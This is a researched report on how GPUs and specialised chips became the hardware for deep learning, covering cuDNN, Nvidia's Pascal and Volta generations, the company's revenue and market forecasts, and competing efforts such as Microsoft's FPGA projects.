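Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, heard about CUDA from his students in about 2008. He told Sequoia Capital that they said it was "not that easy to program" but might let them train larger networks. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, helped build a GPU server in his dorm room, and the group used it for its first deep-learning experiments.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng published some of the earliest measurements in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). They wanted to train a network with 100 million weights. The published networks of the same type that they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. They used one Nvidia GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small processors and 1 gigabyte of memory. Copying data between the computer and the card was slow, so they kept all the weights on the card and sent training examples to it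 in large batches.

The table gives the time to process a million examples in single layers of different sizes. The CPU had two cores.

| Weights | CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

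The GPU's advantage grew with the size of the network, partly because the CPU was disproportionately slow on large ones. Between the second row and the last, the number of weights rose about elevenfold, while the GPU took about nine times as long and the CPU 42 times as long. If the CPU's time had grown only in proportion to the weights, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast in the last row. On another design, in which each unit saw only a patch of the image, the speed-up was about tenfold. With a GPU, Raina and colleagues could train a four-layer network with 96 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks.

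They also wrote that using more weights or more training data "might produce very significant performance benefits". They thought their networks were too small, whereas the planners of Google's first TPU worried about having too many users.

In 2012, AlexNet drew much wider attention to training neural networks on GPUs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained its 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so they put half of it on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. They wrote that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would probably be enough to improve their results.

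### Three servers against a thousand

Google's cat experiment of the same year had needed 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained a similar network of 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days on three servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. ("COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing.) The team included Ng, as well as Catanzaro, who by then worked in Nvidia's research department.

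As with Google's later training machines, the main difficulty was communication. If each GPU held a copy of a neural network with 250 million weights, it could calculate the changes to those weights for one image in milliseconds, but sending them over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues therefore linked their servers with InfiniBand, a type of network from supercomputing that was up to 56 times as fast. They also divided the neural network among the GPUs, so that each GPU handled one region of the image and exchanged data with the others only where a unit needed inputs from another region.

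Their first program ran at only 300 billion operations a second on cards that could exceed a trillion. Each unit in their network took input from a small patch of the image, so the GPU had to do scattered calculations instead of large matrix multiplications. They changed the network slightly so that blocks of units shared a patch. The GPU could then compute each block as one matrix multiplication, and the speed rose to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second.

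Huang's 2016 essay *Accelerating AI with GPUs* turned the result into the slogan that 12 Nvidia GPUs did the work of 2,000 CPUs. The numbers fit the paper if each of Google's CPUs had eight cores. But the comparison reflects software and networking as much as chips. If each core could do 20 billion operations a second, a reasonable assumption for the time, Google's machines had a combined top speed of 320 trillion. The 12 GPUs actually delivered about 10 trillion, so if the two systems matched, Google's was running at about 3% of its top speed, presumably because its cores spent most of their time waiting for data or for one another.

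Coates and colleagues trained the larger network, which had 11 billion weights, on all 16 of their servers. In both networks, they looked for units that had learned to respond to particular objects and measured how well the best unit could tell images with the object from images without it.

| Object | Guessing | Best unit, 1.8 billion weights | Best unit, 11 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
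| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The larger network, with six times as many weights, did worse on all three. Coates and colleagues could improve its results slightly by adjusting it, and they suspected that networks of this size needed new methods. The network learned without labels, so the result does not contradict AlexNet, which had labels for every photograph. Still, the first Nvidia employee to champion deep learning had just co-authored a paper showing that GPUs made enormous networks affordable, but not that such networks performed better.

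### A rejected prototype

Coates and colleagues suggested that other researchers could use their methods if somebody packaged them as a software library. Catanzaro was already working on one. Stephen Witt, a journalist who has written a book about Nvidia, described what happened next in an April 2025 article for Air Mail. Early in 2013, Catanzaro showed his prototype to Nvidia's software team, who "panned it". He then took the idea directly to Huang, who knew little about AI but spent a weekend reading about it. By the middle of the year, Huang had told him that the library was the most important project in the company's 20-year history. Huang had also written "OIALO", for "once in a lifetime opportunity", on a whiteboard.

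Catanzaro's own account in *Working AI* is much less dramatic. He says the work with Stanford attracted a lot of attention at Nvidia, which then decided to turn his "little research prototype" into a product. He does not mention a rejection, but he was a vice-president of the company when he gave the interview and had little reason to embarrass his colleagues. Both versions could be true if the software team turned him down before the Stanford results became widely known.

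Catanzaro had to bring Huang the idea, and Ng's group had written four years earlier that GPUs could transform deep learning. So Huang can't literally have understood the importance of AI "immediately, before anybody", as David Kirk, Nvidia's former chief scientist, told Witt. Huang's contribution was to overrule his own software team and give the project priority, which was an unusual decision for the head of a company that made most of its money from games.

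Other companies saw the opportunity too. The paper describing the finished library, which appeared in October 2014, listed Catanzaro as an employee of Baidu, the Chinese search company that Ng had also joined. Catanzaro returned to Nvidia in 2016 to start a deep-learning research group and was at first its only member.

### What cuDNN does

Nvidia released the library, called cuDNN, in September 2014, according to InfoQ's *Nvidia Introduces cuDNN, a CUDA-based library for Deep Neural Networks* (2014). Before then, each research group had to write its own fast GPU routines for the main steps of a neural network, and rewrite them when Nvidia changed its chips. Nvidia's engineers now took over that work. Most researchers would use the library through popular deep-learning programs such as Caffe and Torch, without noticing it.

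The hardest routine was convolution, in which a unit applies the same weights to every patch of an image. One way to turn this into matrix multiplication is to copy the patches into a matrix. Take an image of three rows, with the values 1, 2, 3 in the first, 4, 5, 6 in the second and 7, 8, 9 in the third. It contains four patches of two by two pixels, and each becomes a column:

| Patch | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
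|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Second number | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Third number | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Fourth number | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

If the unit's weights are 1, 0, 0 and 1, multiplying that row of weights by the matrix adds the first and last numbers in each column, which gives 6, 8, 12 and 14. Each additional unit adds a row of weights, so a single matrix multiplication calculates the whole layer.

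The drawback is that the matrix takes more memory than the image. The image had nine numbers and the matrix has 16, because the patches overlap and the 5 in the middle appears four times. Larger patches overlap far more. One layer that Chetlur and colleagues tested takes nine-by-nine patches from 128 images at a time. By my calculation, its inputs need about 0.2 gigabytes and the matrix of patches would need about 12.5, roughly the entire memory of the K40, the Nvidia card they used for most of their tests.

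The cuDNN routine never stores the whole matrix. GPUs already multiplied large matrices in small tiles, copying each tile into the fast memory on the chip. The routine works out which pixels belong in the next tile, fetches them from the original image while the chip multiplies the current tile, and discards them after use. It does some extra arithmetic to find the right pixels, but it needs no additional space in the card's main memory.

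Chetlur and colleagues compared cuDNN with two existing programs on five typical layers. It ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, Krizhevsky's own program, which was very good with large batches of images but slowed down with batches of 64 or fewer. It ran at 1 to 1.41 times the speed of Caffe's routines. cuDNN reached only 23% to 35% of the K40's top speed. On the GTX 980, which had a newer design, it reached 30% to 51% without any changes by the user.

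They also trained a complete image network in Caffe, where cuDNN cut the total time for 200 steps from about 290 seconds to 213, making the program 1.36 times as fast. (The paper prints times a thousand times longer, evidently because it labels milliseconds as seconds.) This gain was modest compared with the tenfold improvements that researchers had already achieved by moving from CPUs to GPUs. The library's larger benefit was convenience, since Caffe's users could switch it on with a single setting.

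Nvidia's engineers also wrote in the paper that the saved memory left room for larger models and datasets. They credited GPUs with letting researchers train higher-capacity networks that were much more accurate. Baidu reported that cuDNN had already enabled it to use larger models. So by 2014 people at Nvidia understood that some of the demand for their chips came from networks getting bigger.

### The Friday email

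Nvidia's change of direction is often said to have happened over one weekend. Greg Estes, a vice-president of corporate marketing, recalls that Huang sent an email on a Friday evening saying that everything was going to deep learning and that Nvidia was "no longer a graphics company". Estes says it was an AI company by Monday morning.

The story seems to have first appeared in print about ten years after the event. Digital Trends credits it to Witt's profile of Huang in The New Yorker, which was out by 27 November 2023, when Silicon Florist's *Profile of Aloha High and Oregon State alum Jensen Huang* (2023) quoted from it. Witt used the same quotation again in Air Mail in 2025. All the versions therefore come from what one marketing executive told one journalist when Nvidia was already worth about a trillion dollars. None gives the date of the email or reproduces its text.

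Huang's description of how he manages Nvidia makes a sudden conversion unlikely. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he never surprises his staff with a manifesto. When he learns something important, he keeps bringing it up with employees, managers and the board until the decision seems obvious to them. He gave deep learning as an example, saying that by the day he said "let's go all in", he had already been preparing the different parts of the company for it. An email could well have marked that day. If so, Estes remembers the announcement of a decision that Huang had spent months persuading people to accept.

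The dates also point to a gradual change. Catanzaro was working with Ng's group by early 2013, but the first version of cuDNN did not come out until September 2014, more than a year after Huang reportedly called it the most important project in Nvidia's history. Nvidia launched the GTX 980 for gamers that same month. It was still a graphics company, and its income from games helped pay for the work on AI.

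### Customers before a market

Huang wrote in 2016 that AI researchers around the world had discovered Nvidia's GPUs by 2011. He later told Sequoia Capital that Ng's laboratory, Hinton's in Toronto and Yann LeCun's in New York had all contacted Nvidia around the same time. By 2014, before cuDNN could have had much influence, most entries in the ImageNet contest used GPUs. Witt's statement in an interview with Fortune (2025) that Nvidia built its technology for AI "without any users, without any customers" therefore does not fit deep learning. It is a fair description of CUDA's earliest days, although molecular biologists and oil companies were using CUDA by 2007.

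Nvidia had to predict how many more customers would follow. A few university laboratories buying gaming cards were worth almost nothing to a company of its size, and Stevens describes AI chips as still a "zero billion dollar market" in 2015. That is an exaggeration if Google really ordered about $130 million worth of GPUs in 2014, but it probably reflects how the board saw the risk. Huang wrote in a 2016 essay that the number of companies working with Nvidia on deep learning had grown nearly 35-fold in two years, to more than 3,400, so there must have been only about 100 at the start of 2014. There were presumably even fewer in mid-2013, when Huang reportedly made up his mind.

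He could afford to act on so little evidence because the first step, writing the cuDNN library, was cheap. Five of the seven people who wrote the cuDNN paper worked at Nvidia. Even if the library took ten engineers two years, it would have cost $8 million at the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for each Google engineer, whereas Catanzaro describes each new GPU as a multi-billion-dollar investment. If deep learning had disappointed, as AI had several times before, Nvidia could still have sold the same chips to gamers and scientists.

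Unlike Google, Nvidia also did not need its own theory of why demand would grow. Its early deep-learning customers wanted to train larger networks, and some, such as Ng, had said so since 2009. Huang could sell them GPUs whether or not he agreed that making networks larger would keep improving them, as long as enough customers believed it and had the money to try.

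## What did Nvidia build, spend and forecast from 2015 to 2017?

Nvidia had needed only a few engineers to build the cuDNN library. Changing the chips was a larger commitment, because circuits that help only neural networks take up space that could have served other customers. Nvidia's first chip for neural networks was still largely a scientific processor, and only the next one had circuits that did little except multiply matrices.

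### The 2015 conference

Huang promoted deep learning at Nvidia's developer conference in March 2015. One of his examples was a network that wrote captions for photographs, which Andrej Karpathy had built during his doctoral research. According to Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA GTC 2015 Revisited* (2026), Karpathy recalled 11 years later that Huang had called deep learning the next big thing before an audience of mostly gamers and people from scientific computing. Karpathy had reason to remember the speech fondly, but his account is consistent with Huang's enthusiastic essays from the following year.

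Nvidia gave investors a more balanced picture two months after the conference. According to The Next Platform's *The Embiggening Bite That GPUs Take Out Of Datacenter Compute*, the company's managers described markets worth $21.5 billion. They put data-centre computing, which included scientific simulation as well as deep learning, at $5 billion, the same as each of the markets for games, cars and graphics delivered from data centres. Graphics for professional designers made up the remaining $1.5 billion.

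### Pascal

Nvidia announced the P100 in April 2016. It was the first chip of a new generation called Pascal, and it had three features that helped with neural networks:

- **Half-precision arithmetic.** The P100 could do about 10 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 21 trillion on 16-bit numbers, according to slides from NVIDIA (2018). Neural networks usually work well with 16 bits, while scientific simulations often need 64.
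- **NVLink.** This is a fast direct connection between GPUs. It helps when several of them train one network, but also with simulations that are too big for one GPU.
- **Stacked memory.** Nvidia put piles of memory chips in the same package as the processor, much as Google did in its second TPU. This helps any program that spends its time waiting for memory.

Half-precision arithmetic was the only feature of the P100 that served deep learning almost exclusively. The chip could also do 5 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, which neural networks don't need, so Nvidia had clearly designed it for supercomputers too. In his 2016 essay *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution*, Huang called Pascal the first GPU "optimized for deep learning". According to The Next Platform, the first features aimed at machine learning appeared in Maxwell, the previous generation.

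Huang also wrote that Pascal could train networks 65 times larger or faster than the GPU Krizhevsky had used for AlexNet. But his footnote instead compares a computer with eight P100s with the K40, a card from 2013, the year after AlexNet. If the baseline was a single K40, each P100 was about eight times as fast. That was still a large gain for three years, and some of it came from better software.

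In September 2016 Nvidia added two Pascal cards for inference, the P40 and the P4. The P4 needed only 50 watts, so it could fit into ordinary servers in large data centres. A new program, TensorRT, prepared trained networks to run on the cards, for example by merging steps and storing weights in 8 bits.

### A computer for training

Nvidia also began to sell a complete computer for deep learning, the DGX-1. It contained eight P100s linked by NVLink and came with the software installed. Huang claimed it could train a network faster than 250 ordinary servers.

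In 2019, Nvidia showed investors a cost comparison that listed the DGX-1 at about $120,000, according to The Next Platform's *The Still Expanding Market For GPU Compute*. By then the machine contained newer GPUs. A realistic alternative was a pair of servers with four GPUs each, at about $45,000 per server. The DGX-1 cost about $30,000 more than the pair, but it had faster links and needed less setup. Few people would have trained large networks on 250 CPU servers by then, which would have cost $2.25 million at the comparison's price of about $9,000 per ordinary server, nearly 19 times as much as the DGX-1.

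Benevolent.ai, a London company that uses deep learning to look for new drugs, received one of the first DGX-1 machines. Other early customers included the software company SAP, which received two, and Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras and used the DGX-1 to train its networks. Nvidia itself was a far bigger user. Its brochure *Computing for the Most Demanding Users* describes SATURNV, a supercomputer Nvidia built by connecting 124 of the machines. SATURNV's 992 GPUs had a combined top speed of about 21 petaflops in half precision, nearly twice that of the 256-chip pod Google put into service in 2017.

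By August 2017 Nvidia had shipped DGX systems to more than 300 customers, and another 1,000 were considering them, The Next Platform reported. If 300 customers had each bought two machines at $120,000 apiece, they would have spent $72 million, less than 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since early 2016. Some customers may have bought many more, but Nvidia probably still earned most of its data-centre revenue from the chips and cards it sold to server makers and cloud companies.

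### Volta and the Tensor Core

The next generation, Volta, included circuits that neither games nor most simulations of the time could use. Nvidia began shipping its first Volta chip, the V100, in the first half of 2017. The new circuits, called Tensor Cores, each perform one calculation:

D = A × B + C

A, B, C and D are matrices with four rows and four columns. The numbers in A and B have 16 bits, and those in C and D have 32. To get each number in D, the circuit multiplies the four numbers in a row of A by the four in a column of B, adds up the products, and adds the matching number from C. D contains 16 numbers, so the calculation takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

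The small layer used earlier had two units and three inputs, so to run it on a Tensor Core, a programmer would fill the empty places with zeros. The first row of A would hold the first unit's weights (0.5, −1, 1 and 0), and the second row the second unit's (1, 0, −1 and 0). The first column of B would hold the inputs (1, 2, 3 and 0). If C is all zeros, the first column of D begins with 1.5 and −2, the same sums as before. The other three columns of B can hold the inputs for three more requests.

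The layer is too small to use the Tensor Core well. Even with four requests, only 24 of the 64 multiplications are useful. Larger layers avoid this because the software cuts their matrices into four-by-four blocks. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, each block of results needs 250 Tensor Core calculations. Each calculation adds its products to the running total in C, and the result becomes C in the next calculation. The total has 32 bits for the same reason as in Google's training chip.

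The V100's Tensor Cores had a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second. In its slides, Nvidia presented this as a 12.5-fold improvement over the P100 for training, but that figure compares 16-bit multiplication on the V100 with 32-bit arithmetic on the P100. The V100 was six times as fast as the P100 when both used 16-bit arithmetic. It was only about 1.5 times as fast in 64-bit simulations, which shows that Nvidia's designers had concentrated on deep learning.

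Volta kept the 64-bit circuits and was still designed for more than neural networks. Huang told analysts in August 2017 that Nvidia's GPU was "basically a TPU that does a lot more", and argued that the owner of a data centre needs one processor for many kinds of program. In a 2016 essay, he had written that "GPU-accelerated computing is the horse to ride". He was betting that GPUs would become the standard processor for deep learning and other heavy computing, which could happen even if particular networks or applications failed.

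### What the $2 billion paid for

Huang described Pascal as a $2 billion investment and the work of several thousand engineers over three years. He did not break down the figure. If there were 3,000 engineers, that is about $220,000 per engineer per year, which is plausible for salaries and other costs. The best guide to Volta's cost is Catanzaro's later remark that each new GPU is a multi-billion-dollar investment.

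The $2 billion covered the whole Pascal generation, which included gaming cards, cards for designers, the two inference cards and the P100. Nvidia spent $1.33 billion on research and development in the last full year before Pascal's launch. If it had spent about the same in each of the two previous years, Pascal took about half of the company's research budget over those three years. Nvidia needed new gaming cards every couple of years, so it would have had to do most of that work even if nobody had wanted to train a neural network.

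Nvidia has not published what it spent on deep learning alone, which would cover extras such as the half-precision circuits and the P100's own layout. Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $80 million for designing a specialised chip suggests the order of magnitude, but the P100 probably cost more because it was unusually complex.

### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the year in which it ends (Our World in Data, 2026), so fiscal 2016 ended on 31 January 2016 and covered most of 2015. The table uses the figures in NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2018), the company's annual report to the US stock-market regulator.

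| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 2,818 | 4,060 | 5,513 |
| Graphics for professionals | 750 | 835 | 934 |
| Data centre | 339 | 830 | 1,932 |
| Cars | 320 | 487 | 558 |
| Chips for other manufacturers, and licences | 783 | 698 | 777 |
| **Total revenue** | **5,010** | **6,910** | **9,714** |
| Research and development | 1,330 | 1,460 | 1,800 |
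| Operating income | 747 | 1,934 | 3,210 |

Nvidia grew slowly in the two years before these. NVIDIA (2016) reported total revenue of $4.68 billion for fiscal 2015, so revenue grew only 7% the next year. Operating income was $496 million in fiscal 2014 and $759 million in fiscal 2015.

The data-centre business was not growing quickly either. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Q4 FY 2016 Results* reports that it brought in $97 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2016, 10% more than a year earlier. That implies about $88 million for the last quarter of fiscal 2015. In the first quarter of fiscal 2015, The Next Platform reports, sales of Tesla cards (Nvidia's GPUs for data-centre computing) came to $57 million, and there was hardly any other data-centre business. The total for fiscal 2015 was therefore probably around $300 million, not much less than the following year's $339 million. Huang thus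 had few new sales to support his prediction in the year after his conference speech. Rapid growth came with Pascal, as data-centre revenue rose by 145% in fiscal 2017 and 133% in fiscal 2018.

Some of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had nothing to do with neural networks. It included sales for supercomputers and for GRID, which runs office workers' graphics on a central server. The Next Platform estimated that in the quarter ending in July 2017, GRID brought in about $83 million and Tesla cards $333 million. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said sales for scientific computing had doubled in the previous quarter. But many researchers still trained networks on gaming cards, which Nvidia counted as gaming revenue.

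Nvidia's research budget grew by 35% in two years while revenue grew by 94%, so research fell from 27% of revenue to 19%. These figures don't suggest that the company staked everything on one idea, but it could have moved engineers to deep learning without raising total research spending. In fiscal 2016 it began to close Icera, its phone modem business, which would have freed money for other projects.

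Some investors worried about Nvidia's spending anyway. At the company's analyst day in May 2017, Kress said she expected profit margins to grow, according to Benzinga's *Here's What You Missed From Nvidia's Analyst Day*. Operating income rose from 28% of revenue to 33% that year.

### How gamers lowered the risk

Nvidia's products shared one basic design, so the company could spread the cost of developing each generation over all its customers. In the annual report, Nvidia calls this "leveraged investments in R&D" and says different software lets the same technology serve several markets.

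In fiscal 2017 and 2018 together, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $2.76 billion and its gaming revenue was $9.57 billion. The company kept about 59% of its revenue after paying to make its products. If that margin applied to both businesses, the data-centre business would have had about $1.6 billion left for research and everything else, less than the $2 billion Huang said Pascal cost. Gaming would have had about $5.7 billion left, almost three times Pascal's cost.

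Nvidia therefore risked little more than the cost of the extras, whereas a start-up making chips only for neural networks risked everything.

Nvidia could also sell a flexible chip to buyers its designers had not planned for. In the quarter ending in July 2017, it sold about $150 million worth of special GPUs to cryptocurrency miners, nearly half of The Next Platform's estimate for Tesla card sales.

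The protection was weaker for Volta. Huang told analysts that a Volta card cost about $1,000 to make, too much for most gamers, and Nvidia kept selling them Pascal cards. In 2017 sales to data centres therefore had to justify much more of Volta's cost. Nvidia had good evidence that they would, because these sales had already more than doubled in the year before the V100 went on sale.

By 2019, according to The Next Platform, Nvidia had switched to designing its architecture for data centres first and then selling gamers a modified version. Gaming still supplied the large volumes. In *NVIDIA GPU Computing*, a slide presentation by an Nvidia engineer, Oberman (2017) put the number of GeForce gaming users at 200 million.

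### Cars, phones and virtual reality

Deep learning was one of many new businesses Nvidia was trying to build. Its car business looked about as promising at first, with revenue of $320 million in fiscal 2016, almost as much as data centres. Nvidia sold screens and entertainment systems for dashboards, and it was developing computers for self-driving cars under the name DRIVE. More than 80 companies were using its DRIVE PX 2 computer for development in 2016, and more than 320 organisations were working with DRIVE by early 2018. But in the two years after fiscal 2016, car revenue grew by 74%, while data-centre revenue grew almost sixfold.

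Nvidia's Tegra processors, designed for phones and tablets, had been a costly failure in that market. AnandTech described Nvidia's mobile results in fiscal 2016 as very poor. The division that made Tegra lost $239 million that year on revenue of $559 million. Nvidia had a further $131 million in restructuring costs, mostly from closing its modem business. It found other uses for Tegra, mainly in cars and Nintendo's Switch games console, and in fiscal 2018 the division made $303 million in profit.

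Nvidia was also investing in virtual reality software, a television box called Shield, a service that streams games over the internet, and small computers for robots and cameras. In early 2016, an investor could not have told from revenue alone that deep learning would be the most successful of Nvidia's investments.

But several of these bets would have failed together if neural networks had stopped being useful. Self-driving cars, robots and smart cameras need neural networks to recognise what is around them, and Nvidia expected their makers to train those networks on its data-centre GPUs. The 2016 brochure presents most of the new businesses as uses of deep learning.

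### The $30 billion forecast

At its investor day in May 2017, Nvidia estimated that the data-centre market, meaning customers' potential spending with all suppliers, would be worth about $30 billion by 2020. The company set no target for its own sales, according to Market Realist's *NVIDIA's GPU-Accelerated Computing on the Rise* (2017). At least the inference part of the estimate covered hardware more broadly than chips, as Edge AI and Vision Alliance points out.

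The table combines two reports by The Next Platform, from August 2017 and spring 2018. An exaflop is a billion billion floating-point operations a second. For inference, Nvidia counted operations on 8-bit whole numbers instead.

| Use | Computing at the start | Computing in 2020 | Growth | Market in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.4 exaflops | 55 exaflops | 39 times | $11 billion |
| Inference | 50 billion billion operations a second | 450 billion billion | 9 times | $15 billion |
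| Scientific computing | 0.6 exaflops | 8 exaflops | 13 times | $4 billion |

The first report dates the start of the growth in training, at 1.4 exaflops, to 2013, and the second dates it to 2016. The difference changes the forecast a great deal, because a 39-fold increase requires growth of 69% a year over seven years but 150% a year over four.

The later date is more believable. A server GPU of 2014 could do about 4 trillion operations a second, so 1.4 exaflops would have required 350,000 of them. Nvidia had sold only 450,000 Tesla cards from 2008 to the spring of 2015, and many of those were running scientific simulations.

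Nvidia expected the computing used for training to grow about four times as much as the computing used for inference. It still thought inference would be the larger market, because customers would need much more of it. *Deep Learning AI In the Enterprise*, an Nvidia slide deck for customers, supports the training forecast by comparing an image network from 2015 with 60 million weights, a speech network from 2016 with 300 million and a translation network from 2017 with 8.7 billion. By Nvidia's figures, the computing they required rose about 14-fold. The three networks do different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show how fast any one application was growing.

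For inference, Huang had argued in 2016 that tens of billions of internet queries a day would soon need AI, with billions of extra operations for each. Those queries can't account for Nvidia's forecast for 2020. If 50 billion queries a day each took 10 billion operations, the average load would be about 6 million billion operations a second. Even 30 times that capacity, to allow for busy hours and processors running well below their top speed, would be less than a thousandth of the forecast. Nvidia must have been counting much heavier work, such as analysing video, or expecting far larger networks to answer the queries. It may also have counted a lot of idle capacity.

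### What happened next

Matthew Ramsay, an analyst at the investment bank Canaccord Genuity, wrote after the investor day that even a third of the forecast $30 billion market would be a huge opportunity for Nvidia. That third, $10 billion, was about five times Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2018. By fiscal 2021, which covered most of 2020, that revenue had grown to about $6.7 billion, or 22% of the forecast market, including sales from Mellanox, a networking company Nvidia had bought that year. It is harder to determine whether the whole market reached $30 billion, because Nvidia's revenue excludes the servers around its chips and its competitors' sales.

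By then Nvidia had already raised its estimate, telling investors in March 2018 that the market would be worth about $50 billion by 2023. ARK Invest, an investment firm, found this hard to reconcile with Intel's data-centre business, which was smaller than $50 billion. But it thought the market could approach that size in five to ten years if accelerators replaced CPUs as the main processors in data centres. In 2019 Nvidia kept the $50 billion forecast but put the 2018 market at $37 billion, more than it had predicted in 2017 for 2020. It was now counting a wider range of servers, so its successive estimates do not show how much a single market grew.

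All these figures were small compared with Nvidia's later revenue. NVIDIA (2026) reported total revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026. In the three months to 25 October 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier. That was over three times the size of the market Nvidia had forecast for 2020, and about 56 times its data-centre revenue for all of fiscal 2018. The report for that quarter was the first since Huang had stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Kress, who had defended Nvidia's spending in 2017, was running the company in the interim.

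Data centres now provide about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, up from 7% in fiscal 2016, and its other businesses together bring in about $8.2 billion a quarter. Nvidia does not report training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so its accounts don't show whether inference became the larger market, as the company predicted in 2017.

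## What did other companies bet on, and which bets failed?

Google's and Nvidia's investments are famous because they succeeded. People who study only the winners tend to credit their success to their beliefs, even if the losers shared them, which is a form of survivorship bias. Looking at other companies that built or bought hardware for neural networks, including those that failed, helps correct for this.

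### Early chips without a market

Intel announced a neural-network chip in 1989, 24 years before Google started the TPU project. The 80170 had 64 units and 10,240 weights, and it calculated with continuously varying electrical signals instead of digital numbers. The Computer History Museum traces it to a recruiting trip to Caltech in the winter of 1987–88, after which Intel's Bruce McCormick wanted to try out neural networks using new types of rewritable memory. Google's project began instead with an estimate of how many people might use a technology. The museum mentions only one application of Intel's chip, an attempt to guide missiles. The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* recounts that the columnist wrote that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing", but also advised readers not to be left out.

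SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, lists neural-network hardware from IBM, Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and a dozen more organisations. Their engineers hoped to use it for translation, speech and image recognition, and self-driving cars. One Swiss machine arranged up to 40 by 40 processors in a systolic array, a design Google later used in the TPU. Both the applications and the basic circuit were therefore old ideas by 2013.

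Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that these specialized chips failed because general-purpose processors were improving so fast that they could soon overtake them, and because, without a consumer market, the makers could not afford to keep producing new versions. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, adds that some of the chips were too inflexible and others ran types of network that had no proven use.

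LeCun had seen this happen at Bell Labs, where he worked on networks for reading handwriting. A chip called ANNA ran one of these networks in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations. It came close to commercial use for reading envelopes and bank cheques, but the developers eventually chose software on standard signal-processing chips. By the late 1990s, the team's networks were reading 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States.

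The idea that CPUs simply caught up doesn't explain ANNA's failure well. Even at 52% a year, the fastest rate at which CPUs ever improved, a 500-fold gain takes about 15 years. LeCun's explanation is that the performance of the whole system matters more than the raw speed of one part. If a workstation took half a second to run the network, a cheaper standard chip only had to be fast enough to process cheques as they came in. There was eventually demand for the network, but not for the special chip. Google's engineers reached a similar conclusion in 2006, when spare servers could do the work almost for free.

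### Microsoft's reprogrammable chips

Microsoft began experimenting with FPGAs in 2010, three years before the TPU project, but its aim was to speed up web search. According to Microsoft's *Project Catapult*, a trial with 1,632 servers showed that FPGAs could run Bing's decision trees 40 times faster than CPUs alone. A decision tree ranks pages through a series of simple questions and is not a neural network. Microsoft began using the chips for live searches in 2015. It did not start Brainwave, its project to program them for neural networks, until 2016, and Bing put its first deep network on an FPGA in 2017.

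WIRED's *Microsoft Bets Its Future on a Reprogrammable Computer Chip* describes how Doug Burger defended Catapult, the project he led, to Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, in December 2012. Burger argued that hardware makers would not supply what large internet services needed. Ballmer was sceptical, but the head of Bing was already working with Burger. Later, the managers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, wanted help with network traffic, not machine learning, so the team redesigned the hardware for both. Microsoft would have had other uses for its chips if neural networks had disappointed, just as Nvidia could still have sold its chips to gamers.

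The expected gain was much smaller than Google's tenfold target. WIRED reported that the FPGA hardware added less than 30% to the cost of a server and let it process data twice as fast, or about 1.5 times as much work per dollar. Microsoft's own figure for search ranking was 50% more throughput, which implies about 15% more work per dollar. But Microsoft was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on hardware for its online services, so even a modest saving was worthwhile.

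Microsoft argued for FPGAs over fixed chips because neural networks were changing too fast. In *Microsoft unveils Project Brainwave for real-time AI*, Burger (2017) pointed out that the designers of a fixed chip have to choose its operations and number formats in advance. With FPGAs, Microsoft could add a new research idea to its hardware within a few weeks. *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave* (Chung, Fowers and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bing's developers tried new networks every day and that the hardware engineers changed the FPGA design every few days or weeks in response.

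Number formats are the clearest example of the benefit. Microsoft's engineers invented 8-bit and 9-bit floating-point formats with only two or three bits for the fraction. On Intel's newest FPGA, the theoretical top speed was 90 trillion operations a second with the 8-bit format, compared with 31 trillion with ordinary 8-bit whole numbers. The first TPU had about the same top speed as the FPGA did with the new format, but it was two years older and its arithmetic was more precise. With the 9-bit format, three of Microsoft's networks lost 1% to 3% of their accuracy, and a little more training restored it.

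Brainwave also avoided the slow outside memory that had slowed the first TPU. It kept a network's weights in the FPGA's own memory, which was about 1,000 times as fast, and split networks too large for one FPGA across several. In a test with a large sequence network, an early sample of the chip reached 82% of its top speed while handling one request at a time.

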